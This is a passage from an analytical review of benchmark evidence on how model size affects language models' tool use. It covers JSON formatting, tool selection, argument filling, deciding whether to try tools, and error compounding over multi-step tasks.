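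The reason the habit grew with size is less clear. Ye and colleagues suggest the 13B model used a larger training corpus. But they describe one set of about 125,000 conversations for Vicuna-1.5, and Meta trained both underlying LLaMA2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about LLaMA2

On UltraTool, 97% of LLaMA2-70B's JSON answers could be parsed, but a model of the same size failed completely on most of ToolEyes. According to the published descriptions, UltraTool requires one JSON answer at a time, never runs a tool and cleans up the output before parsing it, while ToolEyes requires labelled lines over several turns, runs the tools and counts an extra sentence as an error.

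Which of these differences matters most can only be inferred, but the number of turns can't explain the result on its own. If LLaMA2-70B wrote a readable answer 97% of the time, it would get through about 76% of requests without a formatting error, even if every request took all nine turns and one bad turn ruined a request. It failed on 91%, so it must have formatted its answers far worse in ToolEyes than in UltraTool.

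The clean-up is a more likely explanation. Huang and colleagues call their clean-up thorough but don't list its steps. If it removed text after the closing bracket, it would have hidden the same mistake that made LLaMA2-70B do badly in ToolEyes.

The ReAct format may also contribute to that mistake. In ReAct, unlike in UltraTool, a result is supposed to follow each call, and a chat model might add a request for it. In another of Ye and colleagues' examples, LLaMA2-13B ended a correct call with "Please provide the result."

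Rescoring the original ToolEyes answers without their trailing sentences would be a good test of both ideas. If LLaMA2-70B then overtook the smaller models, the reversal would come from how the benchmark parses answers. If it stayed behind, it would have a deeper problem with using tools over several turns.

### Does a strict format cost smaller models more?

Requiring a strict format may make a model's answers worse, even when a program can read them, because the model has to solve the problem and write correct JSON at the same time. If this hurts small models more, benchmarks that require JSON will make the benefit of size look larger than it is.

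*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-text answers to mathematics, science and logic questions with answers in JSON and three other formats. The six open models tested include two pairs, each from a single developer. Switching from free text to the other formats lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 6.6 points at 8B and 5.8 at 32B. OLMo's accuracy fell by 3.5 points at 7B and 0.9 at 32B, though the larger OLMo is from a slightly later release. The larger model lost less in both pairs, but the differences are small.

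Valid-output rates in the same experiment didn't follow size consistently. OLMo's rose from 39% to 65%, while Qwen3's stayed at about 77%.

Constrained decoding raised the average valid-output rate from 56% to 92% but didn't improve accuracy, which went from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. Most of the loss relative to free text seems to come from asking for the format. Letting the model answer freely and convert its answer afterwards did help accuracy. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of the task.

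*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much bigger differences between models. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without a detailed JSON format, but the format lowered the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 89% to 53%. GPT-4o lost 12 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 28. On easy problems, no model lost more than 4 points.

Fan's explanation is that strong models have spare capacity for formatting and models near their limit don't. This fits the results but is hard to use for prediction. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so their scores gave no way to tell which one was near its limit. Much of Haiku's drop in accuracy also came from answers that were cut off for length, while GPT-4o-mini's drop remained even with four times the space.

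Forcing a function call reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer as a call, because it filled in the arguments without reasoning first. A benchmark that forces a call could therefore underrate a model that needs to reason before it answers.

### Replacing JSON with yes or no

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested how much requiring JSON worsens tool selection. In their alternative, the model writes a short piece of ordinary text in which it thinks briefly, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple parser looks for those words.

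They compared this with each model's built-in tool calling on 32 messages, half to a customer service assistant and half to a mental health assistant. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right tools. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed ones 10.6.

That difference can't be attributed to JSON alone. The new method also makes the model think first, consider every tool by name, and leave the reply to the user for a separate step, and any of these could help. The test also leaves out arguments, the part of a call where a structured format is most useful, and covers only a single turn.

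Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own software, 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 62.3%, and 11 of the models improved. Errors, such as calls that failed outright, fell from 755 to 51. Two models accounted for 627 of the 755 errors, and one of them, Mistral-7B, has no built-in support for tool calls. The drop in errors is therefore weak evidence about a typical model.

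Somma and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on capability, with smaller models gaining more and the most advanced ones less. Their results fit this only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models in the test, gained the most, at 43 points, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS gained only 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 points, though its data are incomplete.

The effect of size is easier to see when comparing models from the same family. The two experiments include three such pairs with complete data, one of them tested twice. The table leaves out a fourth pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Pro, because some of Pro's results are missing. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its GPT-5 models, but nano is the smallest version. The two Llama 4 models each use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has more in total.

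| Smaller and larger model | Experiment | Built-in tool calls (%) | YES/NO lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Original | 38 and 65 | 72 and 77 |
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | Original | 72 and 86 | 82 and 92 |
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | Replication | 59 and 80 | 79 and 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Replication | 39 and 49 | 43 and 43 |

The larger model's lead shrinks in every row, from 27 points to 5 for Llama 4. On this simple task, much of the larger models' apparent advantage came from handling the built-in format better.

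The individual scores are much less reliable than that pattern. With YES/NO lists, Johnson and colleagues measured 83% and 91% for the two GPT-OSS models, about twice what the replication found. With built-in calls, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% in the original and 19% in the replication. Somma and colleagues suspect that the software connecting them to the model caused this difference. If so, a model's score can change by more than 60 points for reasons unrelated to its size or training.

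A different format can also widen the gap between sizes. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python programs on 309 tasks from BFCL, the function-calling test. Programs did at least as well as JSON for 11 of 14 closed models. The other three lost 20 to 27 points, all because they wrote the characters `\n`, which stand for a line break, where the program needed an actual new line, so the code wouldn't run.

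One of the three was GPT-5.4-mini, which tied with the full GPT-5.4 at 79.3% with JSON calls but scored 55.0% with programs, compared with 81.9% for the full model. Patel and colleagues describe the failure as a weakness of older models, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which don't have the problem.

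## Deciding to call, choosing the tool and filling in arguments

A call that a program can parse may still name the wrong tool or contain the wrong arguments. Among LLaMA2 and the first Qwen models, larger models made both mistakes much less often. Some newer models with only a few billion parameters get most simple calls right, so larger ones have less room to improve. Whether a model decides to use a tool at all may follow a different pattern, because in some experiments larger models tried unfamiliar tools less often.

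### Size curves for each step in UltraTool

The table splits the English scores from Huang and colleagues by ability, with GPT-4 for comparison. For tests that cover several steps of a plan, it shows the score for individual steps, not whole examples.

| Ability | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 65.44 | 68.50 | 69.72 | 64.81 | 69.59 | 72.93 | 74.07 |
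| Recognising steps that need a tool | 3.13 | 76.46 | 87.61 | 76.91 | 79.58 | 84.86 | 90.85 |
| Noticing a missing tool | 3.74 | 31.00 | 44.52 | 24.70 | 22.76 | 51.15 | 75.18 |
| Describing the missing tool | 1.37 | 20.08 | 46.94 | 17.05 | 32.21 | 57.98 | 61.17 |
| Choosing the tool | 2.06 | 26.39 | 53.66 | 14.95 | 19.55 | 84.31 | 88.69 |
| Filling in arguments | 2.14 | 26.41 | 43.44 | 32.94 | 43.23 | 63.51 | 83.32 |

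The score falls in only one of the 24 comparisons between neighbouring model sizes. Qwen's score for noticing a missing tool drops slightly, which invalid answers at 14B can explain. The size of the gains is harder to interpret because each test is scored on something different.

Recognising which steps need a tool is a yes-or-no question, and for most steps the answer is no. Plans average 12.3 steps and 2.7 tool calls, so a model that always answered "no" could score up to about 78%. Its actual score would be lower because the test leaves out steps that only group other steps, but a score in the high 70s may still reflect little understanding.

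The share of examples with every step right is more informative, because a model that always answers "no" would score zero. This share rises from 0.4% to 35.7% to 55.5% for LLaMA2, and from 22.7% to 32.5% to 49.0% for Qwen. GPT-3.5 gets 15.2%, less than Qwen-7B, so the test may partly measure how well a model's answers match the annotators' views on what needs a tool.

In the tool-selection test, a model picks one of eight tools for each step that needs one. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and Qwen-7B does only slightly better. Qwen-72B comes within five points of GPT-4.

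Some of the low scores have causes other than bad choices, though. The model also has to list the right steps, and it gets zero for any step whose label doesn't match the reference. For a request about editing a file, Baichuan2-7B added a step about exchange rates and a tool that wasn't among the eight. In the test on arguments, Vicuna-7B brought up exchange rates when responding to a request about weather, transport and food. Both models may have copied from the worked example in the prompt.

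In the argument test, the model is told which tools to use and gets partial credit for text similar to the reference. Similarity is measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Huang and colleagues chose this measure because people can write the same value in many ways, but it rewards similar spelling rather than the same meaning. With the usual conversion to a score between 0 and 1, the date "2024-10-02" would score 0.9 against a reference of "2024-10-01", although a weather tool would then return the wrong day. "1 October 2024" is correct but would score far lower.

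The same models also improve at different sizes in different languages. In Chinese, LLaMA2's tool-selection scores are 0.66 at 7B, 5.96 at 13B and 52.21 at 70B. The 7B and 70B models score about the same in English, but the 13B model scores 20 points lower in Chinese than in English. Extrapolating a straight line from the two smaller models gives a forecast for LLaMA2-70B of 20 in Chinese and 93 in English, but the actual scores are 52 and 54.

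Qwen's scores for filling in arguments also depend on the test language. They start at about 32 or 33 in both Chinese and English, but the 14B model scores 61 in Chinese and 43 in English. A sudden improvement at some size may therefore reflect the language of the test as much as the ability.

### Why the planning scores look flat

LLaMA2's planning score rises by only 4 points from 7B to 70B, compared with 41 for filling in arguments. Much of this difference comes from the narrower range of planning scores, so the small rise doesn't necessarily mean that planning hardly depends on size. GPT-4, the best model in the test, scores only 74 on planning, fewer than 9 points above LLaMA2-7B, but leads it by 81 points on arguments. LLaMA2-70B closes about half of each gap (50% for planning and 51% for arguments).

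The grading method helps explain the narrow range. GPT-4 grades each plan for accuracy, completeness, executability, grammar, structure and efficiency, and gives the separate overall grade shown in the table. A fluent plan can get partial credit even if it is incomplete, and models don't have to produce valid JSON. Grammar grades hardly distinguish the models, with LLaMA2-7B at 86.5 and GPT-4 at 85.2.

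GPT-4's grades correlate strongly with human grades but could still span a narrower range, because shrinking all the differences between grades by the same factor wouldn't change the correlation.

In Chinese, LLaMA2's planning score rises from 46 at 7B to 62 at 13B, then to 63 at 70B. LLaMA2 is mainly an English model, so the 7B version may have scored lower because its Chinese was weak.

### Testing each step separately in T-Eval

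*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested the same LLaMA2 and Qwen sizes with a different method. Its benchmark has 15 tools, for purposes such as travel and finance, and 553 requests that take 5.8 calls on average. GPT-3.5 generated the solutions, and human annotators checked them. In most tests, the model receives the correct solution up to some point and has to supply the next part, so an earlier mistake can't affect the result.

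The six abilities are:

- **Plan:** write the full sequence of calls. A program pairs them with the reference calls by similarity of meaning and rewards those in the right order.
- **Reason:** write the next thought, which a program compares with the reference.
- **Retrieve:** name the next tool.
- **Understand:** supply the arguments.
- **Instruct:** turn a thought that already names the tool and arguments into a call in the required format.
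- **Review:** say what happened after a call, from five options such as success or an input error.

All except Review come in an easier plain-text version and a harder JSON version. Text answers are scored mostly on meaning, while JSON answers must, for example, match tool names and arguments exactly. Each pair of numbers below gives the text score, then the JSON score.

| Ability | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-72B |
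|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 47.0 / 9.1 | 48.7 / 65.1 | 58.0 / 63.1 | 66.2 / 63.1 | 79.6 / 69.7 | 85.1 / 73.4 |
| Reason | 37.1 / 7.1 | 42.4 / 10.5 | 44.7 / 17.5 | 56.4 / 34.1 | 58.6 / 46.1 | 63.5 / 55.4 |
| Retrieve | 30.3 / 3.5 | 42.7 / 6.6 | 62.0 / 17.1 | 89.0 / 35.3 | 95.9 / 55.3 | 76.8 / 65.0 |
| Understand | 36.8 / 12.1 | 45.7 / 13.1 | 67.3 / 22.3 | 77.7 / 46.1 | 65.0 / 64.3 | 84.5 / 66.1 |
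| Instruct | 68.7 / 0.2 | 66.7 / 0.0 | 84.5 / 73.4 | 28.7 / 94.2 | 49.7 / 97.6 | 27.8 / 98.3 |
| Review | 38.6 | 53.0 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 80.3 |
| Overall | 27.4 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 66.3 | 71.4 |

Overall scores rise with size in both families, as they do in UltraTool. Scores for individual abilities rise in 37 of the 44 comparisons between neighbouring sizes.

The two largest falls are in Qwen's plain-text scores between 14B and 72B. Its Instruct score drops by 22 points, from 49.7 to 27.8, and its tool-choice score drops by 19, from 95.9 to 76.8. The tool-choice test has 6,426 cases, so that fall is unlikely to be due to chance. In JSON, Qwen's tool-choice score rises by 10 points between the same two sizes. The Instruct test specifies the tool and arguments in advance, so a low score suggests trouble with the plain-text format, which may also explain most of the fall in tool choice.

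LLaMA2 does much better with text, and Qwen with JSON. In its better format, each family improves at both choosing a tool and filling in arguments with every increase in model size, which agrees with UltraTool's results. Picking the better format after seeing the results makes that agreement somewhat weaker evidence.

T-Eval gives mixed evidence on planning. From 7B to 70B, LLaMA2's planning score in text format rises by 11 points, while its scores for choosing tools and filling in arguments rise by more than 30. It also closes only 26% of the gap to GPT-4 on planning, compared with 52% on tool choice, so planning may really improve more slowly with size in LLaMA2. This isn't a general rule, since Qwen closes 83% of its gap to GPT-4 on planning.

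The benchmarks disagree much more about how the two families compare. Qwen-14B leads LLaMA2-13B by only 1 point on UltraTool but by 29 points on T-Eval. Qwen-7B scores 22 points lower than LLaMA2-70B on UltraTool but beats it on T-Eval. T-Eval's prompt template for LLaMA2 was faulty, as Chen and colleagues reported in ToLeaP, and this may have lowered LLaMA2's scores.

Forecasts from the two smaller models also fail on T-Eval. The straight-line method gives 64 for LLaMA2-70B and 82 for Qwen-72B, both 11 points too high. On UltraTool, the same method was 13 points too low for Qwen-72B. A developer therefore can't use the method's error for a family on one benchmark to correct its forecast on another.

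### How BFCL checks a call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is now the most common test of tool calls. It includes a checker that converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, which lays out the function and the value of each argument, and compares the tree with a reference.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the checker ignores differences in layout and argument order but requires each value to have the correct type. In the Paris example, a model could give the unit before the location and still be right. But if a function requires the number 5, the text "5" is wrong.

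*Notation Matters* (2026) points out that this BFCL scoring method gives the same result every time and needs no language model as a judge. It therefore avoids the problem with UltraTool's planning grades. Other parts of BFCL run the calls, or check the state of a simulated system after each turn of a conversation, according to *LoopTool* (2025).

Some of BFCL's categories test particular steps, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) sets out:

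- **Simple** offers one function and needs one call, so it mainly tests arguments.
- **Multiple** offers several functions but still needs one call, so the model also has to choose.
- **Parallel** needs several independent calls.
- **Parallel-multiple** needs several calls and a choice between functions.

A further category, irrelevance, offers only functions that don't fit the request, and the right answer is to make no call.

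The software around the model still matters. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a separate evaluation library for BFCL because its usual one didn't support function calling. It also used model-specific call parsers where they existed.

### Where single-call scores level off

Wizwand's pages *Function Calling on BFCL Non-Live v3* and *Function Calling on BFCL Live v3* list results for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The non-live tasks are synthetic and were selected by experts, while users contributed the live tasks. In the table, "right function" is the site's function accuracy and "correct call" is its overall accuracy.

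| Model | Non-live, right function (%) | Non-live, correct call (%) | Live, right function (%) | Live, correct call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 86.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.3 | 94.0 | 95.9 | 76.6 |

On non-live tasks, accuracy improves little beyond about 3B. The error rate falls from 13.7% at 1.5B to 7.5% at 3B, but only to 6.0% at 14B. Function choice can't improve much further because even the 3B model almost always chooses the right function.

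Live scores also level off, but in the high 70s. The models usually choose the right function, so most of the remaining errors must be in the arguments or other details. If every correct call has the right function, dividing the rate of fully correct calls by the rate of right function choices gives the share of right choices that led to a fully correct call. This share rises from 75% at 1.5B to 77%, 79% and 80% in the larger models, so filling in arguments still improves with size here, but slowly.

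Mistakes in the benchmark could also lower scores. In ToLeaP, Chen and colleagues estimated that such mistakes cause at least 10% of failures. At 10%, they would explain only about 2 of the 23 points that Qwen2.5-14B loses on live tasks. Unless the true share is much higher, the model itself is responsible for most of these failures.

These results should be read with caution. Wizwand collects scores from research papers, and these entries compare the models with versions modified for speed. The listing doesn't show whether the unmodified versions had extra training for tool calls. Such training could raise small models' scores in particular.

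Newer releases can also make up for size. On the same live tasks, Qwen3-4B scores 77.9%, slightly more than Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama results in Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL (Accuracy)* show a similar effect:

| Family | 8B (%) | 70B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.9 | 77.9 | 10.0 |

From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the 8B model gained nearly 8 points but the 70B model gained only 1. Better training can therefore shrink the benefit of size without making the larger model worse. The same page lists Qwen3-14B at 74.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 74.1%. The second model has about twice as many total parameters but only 3 billion active ones, so neither the total nor the active count alone would have predicted the tie.

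For the newer Qwen3.5 family, LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* reports overall scores of 68.5% for the 27B model, 72.2% for 122B-A10B and 72.9% for 397B-A17B. These scores rise with total size, unlike the same models' scores with ordinary tool calls in *I-PTC*. Because this version of BFCL also includes longer tasks, the overall scores can't show where accuracy on single calls levels off.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

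Most of these tests make it fairly obvious that the model should call a tool. In everyday use, a model may also have to decide whether a tool is worth trying, and the ability to write accurate calls doesn't help if the model doesn't make one.

Older evidence on whether models know when to use tools is limited. WTU-Eval, an early benchmark of this decision, included LLaMA2-13B, but Chen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks whose released code lacks either a working evaluation method or the correct answers, so other researchers can't easily check its results.

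*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) is a benchmark for a harder version of the decision, in which the model has to discover that a useful tool exists. It includes a game in which a model must open 9 to 11 locked doors within a limited number of actions.

Examining a door drops a random key and one of several types of shard. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, which the researchers call grinding, or it can combine the right two types of shard to build a machine that produces the key to any door. The instructions don't mention the machine. Objects have single-letter names that change each time, so that models can't rely on what they have read about similar games.

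The researchers split success into separate parts:

$S = C × R × E + G$

- S is the probability of opening all the doors.
- C, or curiosity, is the probability that the model gets the right shards.
- R, or recognition, is the probability that it builds the machine once it has them.
- E, or efficiency, is the probability that it wins after building the machine.
- G is the probability that it wins without building the machine.

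If a model gets the shards 80% of the time, builds the machine in half of those cases and then wins 90% of the time, wins using the machine add 36 percentage points to its success rate. A model can therefore build the machine less often and still win more often overall, as long as it gets better at grinding.

Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, but recognition fell. Qwen3.5-27B built the machine less often than the 4B model, and Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku.

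Building is usually the better strategy for a player who knows what the machine does. With ten doors, grinding takes about 39 actions on average. With four types of shard, a simple estimate for building is 32:

- about 8 actions to find all four types
- 3 or 4 to try pairs until one works
- 20 to make the keys and open the doors

But the model doesn't know about the machine in advance, so choosing to grind isn't necessarily unreasonable.

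The evidence for a decline with size in this game is limited. The charts leave out Qwen3.5-2B and all three Qwen2.5 models because they rarely built the machine. With the 2B model included, Qwen3.5's building rate would probably rise with size before falling. The three Claude models come from different releases (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8), and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, so differences between them can't be attributed to size alone.

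### Larger models that tried fewer tools

In a second experiment, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave Qwen models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools. Each tool had a one-letter name and the same description, which said that calling it might or might not help. One would give the correct answer and the others "no result". The model could also do the division itself.

To save computation, the researchers ran each problem once with every tool returning "no result", then scored that run repeatedly, treating each tool in turn as the useful one. Recognition in this experiment is therefore just the share of the tools that the model tried before answering. The model could not tell which tool was meant to be useful because their descriptions were identical.

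The results for Qwen3.5 are the clearest. The hint in the last column was that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, but it did not identify which one.

| Qwen3.5 model | Average tool calls, no hint | Recognition, no hint | Recognition with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Without the hint, larger models tried fewer tools but succeeded more often. The overall success rate rose from 46% at 2B to 88% at 27B, because the 27B model solved 157 of 180 problems without tools and the 2B model only 35. If a model can usually do the division itself, it is sensible for it to ignore tools that might be useless.

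The drop in recognition among larger models is harder to justify in the older families. In Qwen2.5, recognition peaked at 0.72 for the 3B model and fell to about 0.15 at 14B and 32B. In Qwen3, it peaked at 0.93 at 8B and fell to 0.06 at 32B. The 32B Qwen3 model made worse decisions than the 8B model, because it tried few of the tools even though it solved none of its problems by hand.

The hint made the recognition curves for Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5 U-shaped, with the lowest scores at middle sizes. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 0.15 to 0.89 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.06 to 0.85. The one-sentence hint made the largest models much more likely to try tools, so their earlier low scores didn't come from an inability to search for the right one.

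Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that small models try tools because they can't do the arithmetic, while middle-sized ones are overconfident and try to do it without them. With the hint, the largest models can often do the division but also try tools as a low-effort backup. They conjecture that the decline in the door game is also the first half of a U-shaped curve.

The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Even with the hint, Qwen3.5-9B called no tools in 80 of its 180 attempts, possibly because it was overconfident. But the researchers inferred confidence from tool calls and example transcripts and didn't test it directly. They propose asking models to estimate their chance of success before they choose, to see whether this restores steady improvement with size.

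The evidence for the U-shape also comes from few models, with only four sizes of Qwen3.5 and no model above 32B in this experiment. For Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the researchers turned off extended reasoning, which might have changed the models' decisions. Real tools normally come with descriptions of what they do, so these results are better evidence of how models explore unknown tools than of whether they notice that a weather question needs a weather tool.

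## Completing tasks that take many steps or turns

A model that books a trip or repairs a program may need a dozen tool calls. Small differences in reliability compound over that many calls, so a larger model could be much more useful even if its scores on single calls have levelled off. In a controlled experiment with two recent families, larger models kept going for longer. Results on benchmarks based on whole conversations are less consistent, and on one such benchmark a 4B model matches models many times its size.

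### How small errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, its chance of getting two steps right is p × p. Every further step multiplies the result by p again, so the chance of completing n steps is:

$S = p^n$

The same rule gives the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length:

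$H = ln(s)/ln(p)$

| Success rate per step | Success rate over ten steps | Horizon length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 9 points but makes the horizon about ten times longer. The effect is strongest near the top of the scale, where single-call benchmarks seem to have little left to measure. On BFCL's non-live tasks, for example, Qwen2.5 makes a correct call 86.3% of the time at 1.5B, 93.0% at 7B and 94.0% at 14B. If a job took ten calls of that difficulty, the three models would complete 23%, 48% and 54% of jobs, and the one-point gap between 7B and 14B would grow to about five points.

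The rule assumes that the success rate stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Real tasks can break all of these assumptions, so the rule can overestimate or underestimate how often a model completes them.

Mistakes often cluster in difficult tasks, which leaves more of the other tasks free of mistakes. Suppose that a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and 80% of steps right in the other half. It averages 90% per step, but it completes 55% of ten-step tasks instead of the 35% that the simple rule predicts. The effect can be large. In UltraTool's test of recognising which steps need a tool, LLaMA2-70B was right on 87.6% of steps and made no mistakes in 55.5% of examples. The simple rule would predict 35% if each example had eight steps, and 20% if each had twelve.

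Recovering from mistakes also helps. A model that repaired half of its mistakes after reading an error message would cut a 5% per-step error rate to 2.5%, and its success rate over ten steps would rise from 60% to 78%. Scores on single calls don't measure this ability.

### Long tasks with no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether size helps a model carry out a long task when it already has the plan and all the information it needs. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

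The experiment covered Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, and Google's Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. All except the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models in each family kept the total correct for many more turns. The task required no planning or factual recall, so the gain must have come from carrying out the steps more reliably.

Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of these models, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, well below Qwen3-32B's near-perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the conversation went on.

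To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further at every size. They call this self-conditioning and argue that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

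Size therefore reduced the first mistakes but didn't stop mistakes from leading to more. Letting the model write out its reasoning before each answer did prevent this. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt also helped, although that works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. Asking the models to check their previous totals had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

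Larger models still lasted for more turns than smaller ones when thinking mode was on and each turn contained ten words instead of one. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model didn't make it as reliable as a larger one.

Sinha and colleagues don't fit a scaling law to these results because no family had more than four sizes, but they describe the gains as non-diminishing. The compounding rule helps explain this, since a steady rise in horizon length needs only smaller and smaller improvements in per-step accuracy.

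The task is also much simpler than real tool use. The models call no external functions, and any developer would use a program to do the addition. Only one plan is correct, and a model gets no credit for fixing an earlier mistake. The researchers also looked through published records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged by hand that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, so these percentages are rough.

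### Whole conversations in WildToolBench

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildToolBench, which has 256 conversations with four tasks each. The conversations are based on patterns in real user logs and use descriptions of about 1,600 public tools. Language models drafted the conversations, and human experts corrected them over several rounds.

Of the 1,024 tasks, a quarter need one tool call, a quarter need several, a quarter require the model to ask the user for missing information, and a quarter need only a reply. Many requests leave something out. For example, after asking about today's weather in Beijing, a user might write only "How about Shanghai?" For tasks that need several calls, the scoring program works out every valid order in advance, so a model can use any of them without losing marks.

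None of the 57 models tested solved all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations. The models include some from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, but not the most recent ones.

The table shows the Qwen2.5 results. The middle column is the session accuracy that the compounding rule predicts, which is task accuracy to the fourth power.

| Qwen2.5 model | Task accuracy (%) | Predicted session accuracy (%) | Actual session accuracy (%) |
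|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.45 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 1.5B | about 40 | 2.6 | 3.91 |
| 3B | 40.43 | 2.7 | 4.30 |
| 7B | 45.02 | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| 14B | 48.44 | 5.5 | 7.81 |
| 32B | 53.03 | 7.9 | 5.86 |
| 72B | 52.05 | 7.3 | 6.25 |

The predictions are never off by more than 2.3 points. They are slightly too high at 32B and 72B and too low at most smaller sizes. Larger models show no sign of handling long conversations better than their task accuracy implies. The low session scores can be explained without a separate weakness in long conversations, because a model that solves half of its tasks will rarely solve four in a row.

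Later tasks in a conversation are harder, though, and larger models lose about the same share of their accuracy as smaller ones. Qwen2.5-72B solves 70.7% of first tasks and 41.0% of fourth tasks, while the 0.5B model falls from 43.8% to 25.4%. At every size, accuracy on the fourth task is between 52% and 58% of accuracy on the first.

Some of this drop comes from the design, because later tasks rely on details from earlier turns. Yu and colleagues also attribute it to self-conditioning, in which a model that has just called a tool tends to call one again even when the user only wants to chat.

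Accuracy also rises more steeply with model size on tasks that need tool calls than it does on average. From the 0.5B model to the 72B model, it rises from 24% to 59% on tasks that need one call and from 5% to 32% on tasks that need several. The two models score almost the same, 82% and 83%, on tasks that need no tool, where a weak model can do well simply by not making a call.

### Which differences are larger than chance

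Task accuracy falls by a point from 32B to 72B, and session accuracy falls by two from 14B to 32B. Before reading either as inverse scaling, it helps to know how much a score would vary with a different sample of conversations. For n right-or-wrong results, the standard error is:

$SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)$

This gives 1.6 points both for a task accuracy near 50% on 1,024 tasks and for a session accuracy near 7% on 256 conversations. The results match, even though there are far fewer conversations than tasks, because scores close to zero vary less.

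The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is about 2.3 points. By the usual standard of two standard errors, differences smaller than about 4.5 points could easily be chance. These figures are approximate. Tasks in the same conversation may be hard for the same reason, which would make task accuracy less certain than the formula gives, but all the models were tested on the same conversations, which should make comparisons between them more precise.

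- **Task accuracy, 32B to 72B:** a fall of 1.0 point, well within chance.
- **Session accuracy, 14B to 32B:** a fall of 2.0 points, or five conversations, also within chance.
- **Session accuracy, 7B to 14B:** a rise of 3.5 points, or nine conversations, which is suggestive but not firm.
- **Task accuracy, 7B to 32B:** a rise of 8.0 points, too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

The results support a real improvement up to about 32B parameters, but don't establish what happens in larger models. Session accuracy is particularly poor at distinguishing large models, because telling a true 6% from a true 8% would take roughly 1,300 conversations, five times as many as WildToolBench has.

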